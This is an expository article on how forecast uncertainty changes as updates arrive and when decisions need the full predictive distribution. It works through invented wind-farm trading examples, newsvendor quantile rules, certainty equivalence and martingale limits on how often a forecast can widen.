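# How forecast uncertainty changes over time, and when decisions need more than the point forecast

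## Forecasts that are updated until the outcome is known

Forecasters usually update a forecast of a fixed future quantity, such as the energy a wind farm will generate at noon tomorrow or the number of coats a shop will sell next winter, as new observations come in, until the outcome is known. *Probability Paths and the Structure of Predictions over Time* (2021) gives the example of the chance of rain on a given day, which can change by the hour. An update can change the best single guess, the uncertainty around it, or both. Meteorologists, statisticians, economists and operations researchers have all studied how this uncertainty changes over time and how people who must act on the forecasts should respond.

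In this example, a wind farm can generate at most 100 MWh in an hour. This morning its owner sold 50 MWh for the hour starting at noon tomorrow, and a forecast provider sends a new forecast for that hour every six hours. The numbers in the table are invented, and its last two columns assume a normal (bell-shaped) distribution.

| Issued | Time left | Expected output | Standard deviation | 10% quantile | Chance of under 40 MWh |
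|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noon today | 24 hours | 50 MWh | 10 MWh | 37 MWh | 16% |
| 6 pm today | 18 hours | 50 MWh | 5 MWh | 44 MWh | 2% |
| Midnight | 12 hours | 50 MWh | 15 MWh | 31 MWh | 25% |
| 6 am tomorrow | 6 hours | 50 MWh | 3 MWh | 46 MWh | under 0.1% |

Between 6 pm and midnight, the expected output stayed the same, but the chance of missing the promised 50 MWh by more than 10 MWh rose from 2% to 25%, perhaps because a weather front had become harder to time. An owner who reads only the expected output would not see this change. As Tankov and Tinsi (2021) explain in *Decision making with dynamic probabilistic forecasts*, a wind producer who faces severe penalties for falling short may need to buy energy when the uncertainty grows, even if the predicted average has not moved.

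### The vocabulary

The 50 MWh is a point forecast, a single number given for an uncertain quantity. Here it is the expected value, which Pinson (2013), in *Wind Energy*, describes as "just the mean of whatever may happen". The predictive distribution is the set of probabilities the forecaster assigns, at a given time, to every possible output from 0 to 100 MWh. A quantile is a point on that distribution. For example, at midnight the forecaster puts a 10% chance on output below 31 MWh, so 31 MWh is the 10% quantile. The spread is the distribution's width, measured in the table by its standard deviation, though the distance between two quantiles could also be used.

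Lead time is the time between issuing a forecast and the outcome, so the midnight forecast has a lead time of 12 hours. A revision is the change from one forecast to the next for the same outcome. In the table, all three revisions of the expected output are zero, while the standard deviation changes by −5, +10 and −12 MWh.

Forecasters get much of the spread in a wind forecast from an ensemble forecast, a set of model runs that start from slightly different conditions or use slightly different models. If fifty runs all put the farm's noon output near 50 MWh, the forecaster can issue a narrow distribution. If the runs range from 20 to 80 MWh, the forecaster can issue a wide one. The six-hour update interval in the example is realistic, since the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a 50-member AI-based ensemble every six hours, according to its *Machine Learning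 Process for AIFS ENS*. ECMWF put the second version of this system into operation on 12 May 2026 (ECMWF, 2026).

Forecasters correct ensembles statistically before using them, because ensembles tend to be biased and too narrow compared with measurements at a particular site. They also have to convert the weather forecast into a power forecast, which adds uncertainty. At the 21 MW Klim wind farm in Denmark, hours with a measured wind speed of 10 metres per second yielded between 6 and 15 MW in the data that Pinson plots, so even a perfect wind forecast would leave some spread in the power forecast. Dantas and Browell (2025), in *Seamless short- to mid-term probabilistic wind power forecasting*, separated the two sources of uncertainty for 73 wind farms in Great Britain over five years. The conversion to power contributed more of the uncertainty at short lead times, and the weather forecast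 contributed more at long ones. The changeover came earlier for offshore farms.

Forecasts are calibrated when the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. If the provider's forecasts are calibrated, output falls below the 10% quantile on about one day in ten. Checking this requires a collection of forecasts, because a single forecast can be compared with only one outcome (Wilkinson and Ferro, 2026, *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*).

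Calibration also doesn't measure how informative a forecast is. Suppose the true standard deviation is 5 MWh on half of all days and 15 MWh on the other half. A forecaster who cannot tell the days apart and issues the same blend of the two distributions every day is perfectly calibrated. A forecaster who can tell them apart is also calibrated, but far more useful. Statisticians therefore want forecasts to be sharp (that is, narrow) as well as calibrated. *Rapid adjustment and post-processing of temperature forecast trajectories* (2019) repeats the usual goal of making the distribution as sharp as possible subject to calibration.

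The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, puts both demands into one number. Write F(x) for the stated probability that output is at most x, and y for the output that the farm delivers. Then

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx,

where 1{x ≥ y} equals 1 if x is at least y and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. For a bare point forecast the score reduces to the absolute error, which makes the two kinds of forecast comparable. If the farm delivers 47 MWh, the four forecasts in the table score 2.7, 1.9, 3.7 and 1.8 MWh, and the bare number 50 scores 3. The midnight forecast does worse than no distribution at all, since its width turned out to be unnecessary. Had the farm delivered 30 MWh, the midnight forecast would have scored 12.8, the confident 6 am forecast 18.3 and the bare number 20. A single score therefore says little about whether a wide forecast was a good one, and forecasters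 average over many days. Dantas and Browell, who fit their own model by minimising the average CRPS, add that one should still check calibration separately.

### One outcome or many dates

Most people know forecast uncertainty from fan charts, where the bands around the forecast line widen further into the future. Pinson shows one for five zones of western Denmark, issued at 6 am on 16 March 2007 and running 43 hours ahead. *Nearest Neighbor Functional Curve Completion for Intraday Probabilistic Revisions* (Terrén-Serrano and Ludkovski, 2026) combines a day-ahead forecast with the morning's measured output to forecast the rest of the day. In its forecast for a Texas wind farm at noon on a June day, the distribution for the early afternoon has a clear peak. The distribution for 8 pm is nearly flat, so almost all outputs are about equally likely.

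Such a fan compares the uncertainty about different hours as seen from one moment, so it doesn't show how the uncertainty about 8 pm will shrink as the afternoon passes. A second invented table, again of standard deviations in MWh, extends the example to two later hours.

| Issued | For noon tomorrow | For 6 pm tomorrow | For midnight tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noon today | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| 6 pm today | 5 | 8 | 13 |
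| Midnight | 15 | 16 | 17 |
| 6 am tomorrow | 3 | 9 | 12 |

Each row is a fan, and every row widens to the right. Each column is a fixed-event forecast sequence: successive forecasts of one and the same outcome, at shrinking lead times. The noon column runs 10, 5, 15, 3 although all four fans have the familiar shape. An operator who reruns the Texas method at 2 pm, 4 pm and 6 pm, and keeps only the forecasts for 8 pm, collects a column of this kind. (Real fans for wind power need not widen at every step either. Output cannot go below zero or above capacity, so uncertainty tends to be small when the forecast is close to either limit.)

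A good deal of forecasting research reads the table diagonally, holding the lead time at 24 hours and moving to a new target each time, which gives 10, 8, 17. Wilkinson and Ferro call this a rolling-event sequence when the forecaster learns each outcome before issuing the next forecast. The standard tests of calibration apply to rolling-event sequences, and they found little discussion of fixed-event sequences of probability forecasts. Tankov and Tinsi note a similar limitation in methods for correcting ensembles. Forecasters usually tune these methods on many days at one fixed lead time, which yields a good distribution for that lead time but no information on how the forecast for a given day will evolve. A provider may therefore have excellent 24-hour and 12-hour forecasts but no description of how the forecast changes between them, which an owner needs when deciding at 6 pm whether to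 trade now or wait for the midnight forecast.

### Selling ahead, trading again, settling up

Electricity producers sell most of their output before they generate it, mainly in an auction on the day before delivery. In the Nordic market that Pinson describes, offers close 12 hours before the delivery day begins, so a wind producer has to rely on forecasts with lead times of 13 to 37 hours. The Texas auction closes at 10 am on the day before delivery. The example's one-hour product is a simplification, since European day-ahead trading moved to 15-minute units for deliveries from 1 October 2025 (NEMO Committee, *15-Minute MTU in SDAC Was Implemented*, 2025).

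After the auction, producers can change their positions on the intraday market as their forecasts change. At midnight, the owner in the example could buy back 10 of the 50 MWh to protect against a shortfall. If the 6 am forecast is narrower, the owner can sell the 10 MWh again at the market price at that time. Buying and reselling may cost the owner money.

Trading stops at a closing time that differs between markets and has been moving later. ACER (2025), the European Union's agency for energy regulators, approved a cut from 60 to 30 minutes before delivery for trade across borders inside the EU, with exceptions for grid operators that need longer. The first borders, among them the one between Croatia and Slovenia, had switched by mid-January 2026, according to HOPS's *European intraday market moves closer to real time* (2026). Britain's continuous market stays open until 15 minutes before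 delivery. ("Gate closure", the usual term, is slippery. In the British rules it means the deadline, one hour ahead, for telling the system operator how much a plant plans to generate.)

A late closing time lets an owner wait for a sharper forecast, but it is worth less if few others are still trading. *Leveraging Continuous Trade Data for Intraday Imbalance Price Forecasting* (Stylpnopoulos, Browell and colleagues, 2026) reports trading volumes for British half-hour products from 2020 to 2023. The median volume still to be traded was 434 MWh an hour before delivery, 202 MWh half an hour before delivery, and 12 MWh in the last 30 seconds before trading closed. In 18.5% of cases, there were no trades in those last 30 seconds. Unmatched offers may still have been available, so low volume does not necessarily mean that a buyer could not trade.

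Settlement covers any imbalance left after trading closes. Under the British rules described in Elexon's *The Electricity Trading Arrangements A Beginner’s Guide*, a generator that produced less than it contracted must buy the difference, and one that produced more must sell the surplus. If the owner's net sales are 50 MWh and the turbines deliver 38 MWh, the owner buys 12 MWh at the imbalance price. Ben Hammouda, Samet and Tempone (2026) stress in *Data-Driven Stochastic Optimal Control for Intraday Electricity Trading by Renewable Producers* that settlement compares energy over the whole delivery period, a detail many models omit. A gust in the last ten minutes can therefore offset a lull in the first ten.

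The term "imbalance charge" can mislead, because whether a deviation costs the producer money depends on the market. Pinson's Nordic example has two balancing prices, one for buying and one for selling, and both are generally worse for the producer than the day-ahead price. Britain now applies a single price to both shortfalls and surpluses, as Elexon's *Imbalance Pricing* explains. Under a single price, a producer that falls short while the country has a surplus may pay less for the missing energy than it earned by selling it. Some traders deliberately stay out of balance. Most decision models in this field assume that a shortfall always costs the producer money.

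### Coats and reservoirs

Pinson notes that a wind farm choosing how much energy to offer faces a variant of the newsvendor problem, named after a seller who must order newspapers before knowing how many people will want one. A clothing retailer faces a version in which the forecast is updated. The retailer places a first order in spring, revises its sales forecast as early orders come in, and can order more until the factory's cut-off date. It then bears the cost of lost sales or unsold coats.

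A reservoir manager preparing for a storm receives a similar sequence of forecasts, with inflow forecasts updated daily or more often. Releasing water early makes room for a flood, but releasing too much leaves too little for the summer. Unlike the wind farm's owner, who can sell back the 10 MWh bought at midnight, the manager cannot recover released water. This difference matters when deciding whether to wait for a later forecast.

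### Two questions

To test whether the changing spread holds information that the expected value lacks, one can compare how far the wind farm's output lands from 50 MWh on days when the midnight forecast has a standard deviation of 15 MWh and on days when it has 5 MWh. One can work out mathematically which patterns of widening and narrowing are consistent with correct updating, but showing that a given provider's widening means anything takes statistical tests on archives of past forecasts matched with outcomes. Tankov and Tinsi's plot for a French wind plant, where the interval does not always narrow as delivery approaches, is only one example, and an interval can also widen for no good reason.

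Archived forecasts do not always show what the forecasters believed. *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts* (2026) quotes a forecaster who told the economist William Nordhaus that he smoothed his forecasts because a more accurate but jumpy series would drive his customers crazy.

The second question is whether acting on the spread saves or earns money. Even a perfectly informative spread may not help, because the best action for some decisions depends only on the expected value. Mathematical analysis can identify these decisions, and the wind farm's cost calculation gives different results for them than for decisions where the spread matters. Simulations can estimate how much money is at stake, but they usually test a strategy under its designer's own assumptions and so tend to overstate its benefit. Results from trading competitions, system operators and experiments with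 people avoid this problem, but there are fewer of them and it is harder to isolate the effect of the spread.

Practitioners have long tended to use point forecasts. Pinson found in 2013 that many power system operators preferred them because they are easier to handle when a decision is due, and in 2025 Dantas and Browell described a shift towards using the full distribution that is still under way. Ben Hammouda and colleagues leave forecast updates out of their trading model because every new forecast changes the equations, and the owner would have to solve the whole problem again.

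## When the expected value is enough to decide on and when it is not

Operators who prefer a single number are right for some decisions. Suppose the wind farm's owner can still choose, without trading costs, how much energy to commit for noon tomorrow. Let q be the commitment and Y the output, which has expected value μ and standard deviation σ. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) sets out the standard approach, which is to assign a cost to every combination of action and outcome and take the action with the lowest expected cost under the predictive distribution. The owner may need the whole distribution or only μ, depending on how the cost varies with q and Y.

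### A charge on the squared error

Suppose the owner pays k(Y − q)², so that an imbalance twice as large costs four times as much. (The organisers of one energy-trading competition used a charge of this kind.) The imbalance Y − q is the sum of the forecast error Y − μ, which averages zero, and the chosen gap μ − q. The expected charge is therefore

E[k(Y − q)²] = kσ² + k(μ − q)².

The owner controls only the second term, and committing q = μ makes it zero. The owner therefore commits 50 MWh both at 6 pm, when the standard deviation is 5 MWh, and at midnight, when it is 15 MWh. With k = €1 per squared MWh, the expected charge rises from €25 to €225, but no other commitment would lower it. Economists call this property certainty equivalence because the owner acts as if the output were certain to equal its expected value. The result does not depend on the shape of the distribution.

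A sharper forecast is still worth money under such a charge. In *Learning to Interpret Forecasts* (2026), customers with a quadratic loss act on the expected value, and a forecast is worth the reduction in expected squared error multiplied by the customer's stakes. A provider who cut the standard deviation from 15 to 5 MWh would save the owner €200 an hour, even without telling the owner what the standard deviation was.

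### Many decisions in a row

Most planners make a series of decisions, each of which affects the next. Certainty equivalence can hold here too, as Herbert Simon showed in 1956 and Theil (1957) showed in *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning*. *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”* (Hansen and Sargent, 2004) gives the conditions. The cost in each period must be quadratic, and the system must be linear, meaning that next period's state is a weighted sum of the present state, the action and outside influences. Limits on stocks or actions must not bind, since a binding limit puts a kink in an otherwise linear decision rule.

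When these conditions hold, the planner can first find the best plan as if all future outside influences were known, then replace the unknown values with their expected values. Theil's result covers only the action taken now, because the planner will choose later actions using later forecasts.

QuantEcon's lecture *Certainty Equivalence* includes code that checks whether the amount of noise changes the best decision. A planner wants to keep a quantity y near zero, where y(next) = 0.9y + u + noise and u is the planner's correction. The loss in each period is y² + u². The code solves the problem for 80 noise levels, with standard deviations from 0 to 3. The best correction is about −0.52y at every level. The noise adds about 28 to the total discounted loss when its standard deviation is 1, and about 252 when it is 3.

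Hansen and Sargent assume normally distributed shocks with constant spread. QuantEcon's more general version lets the outside influences follow a nonlinear process. Their spread can then change between forecasts without changing the planner's decision rule, so under these conditions a planner could ignore those changes.

Production planners have used the result for decades. Bricker, in *QCLD Intro*, describes a model by Holt, Modigliani, Muth and Simon in which a factory chooses its output and workforce under uncertain demand. Aïd, Gruet and Pham (2015), in *An optimal trading problem in intraday electricity markets*, apply the same mathematics to a power company that trades until delivery and then pays a quadratic penalty on any imbalance. For a company without power plants of its own, and with a demand forecast that doesn't drift, the best rate of buying is

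(η(D − X) − P) / ((η + ν)τ + 2γ).

D is the current forecast of customers' demand minus renewable output, X is the energy already bought, P is the market price and τ is the time left. η is the strength of the penalty, and ν and γ measure how far the company's own purchases move the price. The volatilities of the demand forecast and the price appear in the formula for the expected cost but not in the formula for trading.

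Their model also shows that certainty equivalence still nearly holds when there is a limit the planner is very unlikely to reach. If the company owns gas or coal plants, it can run them to cover a shortage, but it can't run them at less than zero to absorb a surplus. With this limit, the problem has no explicit solution, and the spread matters because it affects the chance of ending in surplus. In their numerical tests, a surplus costs about 100,000 times as much as a shortage of the same size. But in tests with a forecast demand of 50,000 MW, a starting price of €50 and up to 50 hours to go, the chance of a surplus was below one in a trillion, so the simple rule was practically optimal.

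### A charge per megawatt-hour

In the two-price markets that Pinson describes, the penalty is proportional to the imbalance, not to its square. Suppose the day-ahead price is €60 per MWh, the owner must pay €90 for each missing MWh, and surplus energy sells for €50 per MWh. Compared with having sold exactly what was produced, each MWh of shortfall costs s = €30 and each MWh of surplus costs r = €10.

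To find the best commitment, consider raising q by one small unit. If output turns out below q, which has probability F(q), the extra unit adds s to the cost. If output turns out above q, the extra unit would otherwise have been surplus, and committing it saves r. Raising q pays as long as sF(q) is less than r(1 − F(q)), so the owner should stop where the two are equal:

F(q) = r / (s + r).

The best commitment is the r/(s + r) quantile of the predictive distribution, which here is the 25% quantile. This is called the newsvendor rule. Pinson credits Bremnes (2004) with first deriving it for wind power, and *Pooling Probabilistic Forecasts for Cooperative Wind Power Offering* (2025) still uses it to find the best offer for a single producer who is indifferent to risk and too small to affect prices.

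For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, a quantile equals μ + zσ, where z is the same quantile of the standard normal distribution. For the 25% quantile, z = −0.674, so the owner should commit 46.6 MWh when the standard deviation is 5 MWh and 39.9 MWh when it is 15 MWh. The expected costs, in euros, are as follows.

| Commitment | Standard deviation 5 MWh | Standard deviation 15 MWh |
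|---|---|---|
| 50 MWh (the expected value) | 80 | 239 |
| 46.6 MWh (best at 5) | 64 | 212 |
| 39.9 MWh (best at 15) | 103 | 191 |

An owner who committed to 46.6 MWh at 6 pm and kept that commitment after the midnight forecast would expect to pay €212, up from €64. Most of the increase is unavoidable, because even the best commitment now has an expected cost of €191. Switching to it would save an expected €21, about a tenth of the bill.

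Trading costs reduce that saving. At midnight, the first MWh bought back lowers the expected imbalance cost by about €6.40, and the last one before 39.9 MWh barely lowers it. If each MWh cost €2 to trade, the owner should stop at 42.1 MWh. The rule also assumes that the owner has to act now. An owner who could wait for the 6 am forecast would also have to consider the value of waiting.

A wider spread can call for a larger commitment. Suppose the clothing retailer pays €40 for a coat, sells it for €100 and clears unsold coats at €20. A missed sale costs it €60 and an unsold coat costs it €20, so the best order is the 75% quantile of demand. If the retailer expects to sell 1,000 coats, it should order about 1,067 when the standard deviation is 100 coats and 1,202 when it is 300. Foster and Stine (2021) point out in *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts* that planning for holiday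 demand with the newsvendor model requires a distribution, not only a point estimate.

A forecast provider who knew the owner's charges could do the calculation and send only the result, 46.6 at 6 pm and 39.9 at midnight. That would be a kind of point forecast, though not an expected value, and it would be wrong for a customer with different charges. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (2026) proves that every farmer does at least as well with a probabilistic forecast as with a deterministic one, and that at least one does strictly better if the forecast contains new information and the farmers' decisions are varied enough. The first part is a fairly weak claim, since a farmer with a quadratic loss could use the mean and ignore the rest of the forecast.

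### Charges for which the spread drops out

Even if imbalances are charged, the spread does not affect the decision when shortfalls and surpluses cost the same and the distribution is symmetric. With s = r = €20, the newsvendor rule gives the 50% quantile, or median, which for a symmetric distribution is also the mean. The owner should therefore commit 50 MWh at midnight, just as at 6 pm.

The expected cost still triples as the spread grows, from €80 to €239, but no response by the owner would help. These figures match the costs of committing 50 MWh in the table because expected shortfall and expected surplus are equal at the mean, so only the sum of the two charges matters.

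The centre of a symmetric distribution is the best commitment even if charges aren't proportional to the imbalance, as long as a surplus and a shortfall of equal size cost the same and each extra MWh of imbalance costs at least as much as the one before. If the distribution is centred on 50 MWh, committing 45 has the same expected cost as committing 55, and committing 50 has an expected cost no higher than either.

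Under a single balancing price, a risk-neutral owner may not need an output forecast at all. If the day-ahead price is p and the balancing price is b, an owner who commits q and delivers Y earns pq + b(Y − q). Each extra MWh committed adds p − b to revenue, whatever the turbines deliver. An owner who expects b to be lower than p should therefore commit the farm's full capacity, and one who expects b to be higher should commit nothing.

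Few owners would want to take positions that extreme. *Day-Ahead Bidding Strategies for Wind Farm Operators under a One-Price Balancing Scheme* (2025) therefore limits the risk by capping a measure based on the expected squared imbalance, with the option of giving surpluses less weight. With this cap, the spread of the forecast affects the bid again. If the cap were 250 squared MWh and surpluses counted in full, the owner could bid up to 15 MWh away from the mean when the standard deviation was 5 MWh, but only up to 5 MWh away when it was 15 MWh.

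### Risk aversion and the power curve

An owner who dislikes risk needs more than the expected output to choose a commitment, even when surplus and shortfall are charged equally. Suppose output will be either 35 or 65 MWh with equal probability, which gives a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 15. Energy sells for €60 per MWh, and every MWh of imbalance costs €20. Committing 50 MWh earns the owner either €1,800 or €3,600, while committing 35 MWh earns either €2,100 or €3,300. Both average €2,700, but committing 35 MWh is safer because it removes the shortfall charge when revenue is already low.

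In this example, every commitment between the two possible outputs gives the same average revenue, but committing the lower output gives the narrowest range of revenue. A risk-averse owner who looks at total revenue should therefore commit 50 − σ, which is 45 MWh at a standard deviation of 5 and 35 MWh at 15. An owner worried only about the size of the imbalance charge would have no reason to move from 50 MWh.

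Jónsson, Ryan and colleagues (2012), in *Risk Averse Bidding of Wind Power*, model risk-averse wind producers as weighing expected revenue against average revenue in the worst few percent of cases. They also give the main argument against accounting for risk, which is that a producer makes 8,760 hourly decisions a year, so good and bad hours largely average out if revenue matters only over a quarter or a year. But when they simulated the plain quantile rule over ten months, it led to several hours of severe losses. No large gains offset these losses, because two-price settlement never rewards an imbalance.

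Risk aversion also makes expected prices insufficient for choosing a bid. A risk-neutral owner whose output is unrelated to the charges can put the expected charges into the newsvendor rule. Jónsson and colleagues point out that this form of certainty equivalence fails for a risk-averse owner, who has to consider the chance of a small imbalance incurring a very large charge. In the case study of a hypothetical American wind site in *Risk management and optimal bidding for a wind power producer*, the best bid depended strongly on risk preferences as well as on expected prices.

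Volatility can affect the action even in the linear-quadratic problems of Simon and Theil, if the planner distrusts the model behind the forecasts. Hansen and Sargent study such a planner, who wants a rule that works tolerably well if the model is somewhat wrong. The planner can still optimise first and then insert forecasts, but the forecasts have to come from a deliberately pessimistic model. How pessimistic it is depends on volatility, so the action does too. Hansen and Sargent also show that a planner with a particular kind of risk aversion would follow the same rule.

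The spread also matters because a turbine's output doesn't rise in proportion to wind speed. The 600 kW turbines at the Klim wind farm produce nothing below 4 metres per second, reach full output at 16 and shut down for safety at 25. If the wind is certain to blow at 24 metres per second, each turbine produces 600 kW. If it is equally likely to blow at 22 or 26, the expected speed is still 24, but the expected output is only 300 kW. So even an owner who needs only the expected output needs the spread of the wind forecast to calculate it. A good power forecast already accounts for the spread, so ignoring it is mainly a risk for users who convert a single wind speed into power themselves.

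A curved or capped power curve also makes the output distribution lopsided. Suppose the farm has a 70% chance of producing 100 MWh and a 30% chance of a storm shutdown that leaves it with 30 MWh. Its expected output is 79 MWh. If surplus and shortfall are both charged at €20 per MWh, committing 79 MWh costs €588 on average, while committing the median, 100 MWh, costs €420. Equal charges therefore justify committing the expected value only when the distribution is close to symmetric, and it usually isn't when forecast wind output is near full capacity.

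### Limits on the chance of a shortage

Some users limit how often shortages may happen instead of putting a price on them. Suppose the owner has sold 50 MWh and must keep the chance of failing to deliver it below 1%, using a battery or a standby generator as a reserve. For a normal distribution centred on 50 MWh, the reserve must be 2.33 standard deviations, which is 11.6 MWh at 6 pm and 34.9 MWh at midnight. The owner can't calculate these amounts from the expected value alone.

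An owner without a reserve could meet the same limit by selling only 38.4 MWh or 15.1 MWh. *Risk Constrained Trading Strategies for Stochastic Generation with a Single-Price Balancing Market* (2017) uses quantiles in a similar way. The producer decides whether it would rather generate more or less than it sells, then sells the quantile that gives that outcome with a chosen probability.

A 1% limit leads to the same choice, the 1% quantile, as the newsvendor rule would if a shortfall cost 99 times as much as a surplus. That quantile is far into the tail of the distribution, where the normal shape is least reliable for wind power, so the owner would do better to take it from the forecast itself than to multiply a standard deviation by 2.33.

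Grid operators set reserves for a whole system, so wind uncertainty is only part of the calculation. Pinson describes how they combine the distributions of demand forecast errors, power station failures and wind forecast errors, then choose a quantile of the total. Suppose all the errors are normal, and the non-wind errors together have a standard deviation of 20 MWh and are independent of the wind error. Tripling the wind forecast's standard deviation from 5 to 15 MWh then raises the total standard deviation from 20.6 to 25 MWh and the 1% reserve from 48 to 58 MWh, an increase of only about a fifth.

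### Would a fixed safety margin do?

An owner facing unequal charges doesn't need a changing predictive distribution if forecast errors are normal and their variance never changes. The economist Clive Granger showed in 1969 that, under these conditions, the best forecast under a lopsided cost is the expected value plus a constant. The owner could therefore use past forecast errors to choose a fixed adjustment, and always commit, for example, a few MWh less than expected.

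*Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss* (Christoffersen and Diebold, 1997) shows that when the variance changes, the best forecast is still deliberately biased, but the size of the bias depends on the current variance. Under proportional charges and a normal distribution, the bias is a fixed multiple of the current standard deviation, as in the newsvendor rule. The paper also covers a cost that rises roughly exponentially on one side and linearly on the other. The bias is then (a/2)σ², where a measures how lopsided the cost is. If shortfalls are on the exponential side and a has a size of 0.1, the owner should commit 1.25 MWh below the mean when the standard deviation is 5 MWh, and 11.25 MWh below it, nine times as much, when the standard deviation triples to 15 MWh.

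They then compared the best forecast with the plain mean and with a constant margin based on the long-run variance. The constant margin is right when the variance equals its long-run average. When the variance is very low, the constant margin is so large that the plain mean does better.

In the wind example, suppose the standard deviation is 5 MWh in half of all hours and 15 MWh in the other half, with charges of €30 and €10 as before. Always committing the mean costs an average of €160 an hour. The best constant margin, 5.4 MWh, reduces this to €134, and adjusting the margin to each hour's standard deviation reduces it to €127. The constant margin achieves about three quarters of the possible saving, and the owner needs only a record of past errors to set it. Christoffersen and Diebold's constant margin, based on the long-run standard deviation of 11.2 MWh, would be 7.5 MWh. In the calm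 hours it costs €81, slightly more than the €80 for committing the mean.

So the objection is partly right when charges are moderately unequal. A changing margin is worth little if the spread barely changes. The remaining €7 an hour in the example is the gain if the forecaster can tell the two kinds of hour apart perfectly, and it will be smaller if the forecast spread is partly noise.

A fixed margin does much worse under a tight limit on shortages. To keep the average chance of a shortage at 1% over the same mix of hours, the owner would need a constant reserve of about 31 MWh. The chance would be practically zero in the calm hours and 2% in the uncertain ones. A reserve that followed the spread would average 23 MWh and keep the chance at 1% in every hour. With the fixed reserve, the owner would pay for a third more capacity and still break the limit in the uncertain hours.

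## How a predictive distribution can change as news arrives

A reserve that follows the forecast spread helps only if the forecaster has good reasons for changing the spread. Probability theory limits how a forecaster who uses all available information can revise a distribution. The spread can widen while the expected value stays the same, but not very often.

### No predictable change in any probability

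Let A be any event, such as the wind farm producing less than 40 MWh, and let p(t) be the probability the forecaster gives it at time t. Write E_t for an average over everything that could still happen, given what the forecaster knows at t. If the forecaster forgets nothing between t and t+1, then

E_t[p(t+1)] = p(t).

This follows from the tower law, which holds that averaging within each possible piece of news, and then over the pieces of news, gives the same answer as averaging over everything at once. A forecaster who expects at 6 pm that the probability will be higher, on average, at midnight already has a reason to raise it.

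A sequence is a martingale if its expected next value equals its present value. Wilkinson and Ferro call a sequence of predictive distributions a measure-valued martingale when the probability of every event has this property. They also prove a converse, that if the sequence is still a martingale after the outcome itself is added as a last, certain forecast, then each forecast is calibrated given all the forecasts before it.

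The expected value of the output is a martingale for the same reason. Tankov and Tinsi point out that every moment of the distribution is one too, meaning the expected value of any power of the output, such as its square. The variance behaves differently because it equals the expected square minus the square of the expected value, and the second term changes whenever the mean moves.

The wind farm's forecast chance of producing less than 40 MWh was 2.3% at 6 pm and 25% at midnight. The martingale property requires the possible midnight values to average 2.3%, so a rise to 25% can happen on at most 9% of such evenings, even if the chance drops to zero on all the others.

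### The variance falls on average

Let Y be the output, m(t) its expected value at time t and V(t) its variance. By definition,

V(t) = E_t[Y²] − m(t)².

The same formula holds at t+1. Averaging it over the possible news gives

E_t[V(t+1)] = E_t[Y²] − E_t[m(t+1)²].

Since m(t+1) averages m(t), its expected square is m(t)² plus the variance of the coming revision. Substituting this gives

E_t[V(t+1)] = V(t) − Var_t[m(t+1) − m(t)].

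The expected variance after the next piece of news is therefore the present variance minus the variance of the revision that news will make to the mean. The variance of the revision cannot be negative, so uncertainty never rises on average. Chen, van Eeden and Zidek (2010), in *Uncertainty and the Conditional Variance*, use this identity to argue that an observation related to the outcome is worth making if it costs nothing, although the value observed may leave the statistician less certain.

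The identity also limits how often the variance can rise a lot. If the variance is 25 at 6 pm, its average at midnight is at most 25, so it can reach 225 on at most one such evening in nine. In general, the probability that the variance grows k-fold or more is at most 1/k.

The shape of the distribution can impose a much tighter limit on how often a forecast can widen. If the 6 pm forecast were exactly normal with a standard deviation of 5 MWh, the chance of producing less than 20 MWh would be about one in a billion. Under a normal midnight forecast with a standard deviation of 15 MWh, it would be 2.3%. These forecasts are consistent only if the wide one follows the narrow one on fewer than one in ten million evenings. Repeating the calculation further into the tail lowers the limit towards zero, so a correct forecaster who always issued normal distributions would never widen them.

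The normal distributions used for the wind farm are therefore only approximations. A forecaster who thinks at 6 pm that a front might become hard to time should issue a distribution with fatter tails, which gives extreme outputs a higher probability. For example, there might be a 10% chance that the midnight standard deviation will be 15 MWh and a 90% chance that it will be about 1.7 MWh. The 6 pm standard deviation would still be 5 MWh, but a very bad shortfall would be more likely than a normal table indicates.

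### News about the noise alone

Suppose the output is 50 MWh plus normally distributed noise. The noise has a standard deviation of either 1 or 3 MWh, with equal probability, and the next forecast will reveal which.

| | Mean | Variance | Standard deviation | Chance of under 44 MWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the news | 50 | 5 | 2.24 | 1.1% |
| After news of low noise | 50 | 1 | 1 | almost 0 |
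| After news of high noise | 50 | 9 | 3 | 2.3% |
| Average after the news | 50 | 5 | 2 | 1.1% |

The forecast starts with a mean of 50 and a variance of 5. The news leaves the mean at 50 and is equally likely to lower the variance to 1 or raise it to 9, so accurate news makes the forecaster less certain half the time. By the law of total variance, the expected variance after the news equals the starting variance minus the variance of the revision to the mean. The mean is never revised here, so the expected variance is still 5.

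The standard deviation does fall on average, from 2.24 to 2, so whether this news reduces uncertainty depends on the measure. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, count a measure of uncertainty as valid if it equals the expected loss from not knowing the outcome in some decision problem. They show that the expected fall in uncertainty then equals the expected value of the news in that problem. If the loss is the squared error, the uncertainty is the variance and the value of a piece of news is the squared change in the mean, so news about the noise alone has no value.

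Under the earlier charges of €30 per MWh of shortfall and €10 per MWh of surplus, the news is worth about €1.50 an hour, even though it doesn't change the expected output. Before the news, the best commitment is 48.9 MWh, with an expected cost of €26.90. Afterwards the owner can adjust the commitment, and the expected cost is either €12.70 or €38.10, which averages €25.40.

News often changes the mean and the spread together. Suppose the low-noise case is centred on 51 MWh and the high-noise case on 49. The variance is 6 before the news and averages 5 afterwards, although it rises to 9 half the time. The average drop of 1 equals the variance of the revision to the mean, which is equally likely to be +1 or −1.

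In this version the first forecast is lopsided, with a longer tail towards low output. Fukasawa and Matsushita (2020), in *Realized cumulants for martingales*, explain where such lopsidedness comes from, extending a result by Neuberger. The third central moment, E[(Y − m)³], is negative when the longer tail is on the low side. It equals the expected sum, over all remaining steps, of

(revision of mean)³ + 3 × (revision of mean) × (revision of variance).

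Here the revisions of the mean are symmetric, so their cubes cancel. The variance falls by 5 when the mean rises by 1, and rises by 3 when the mean falls by 1, so the second term averages −12. An owner who sees a long lower tail may therefore be facing a future in which bad news about output arrives together with a wider spread. (A small chance of a large downward revision, with no link to the spread, would also produce a long lower tail.)

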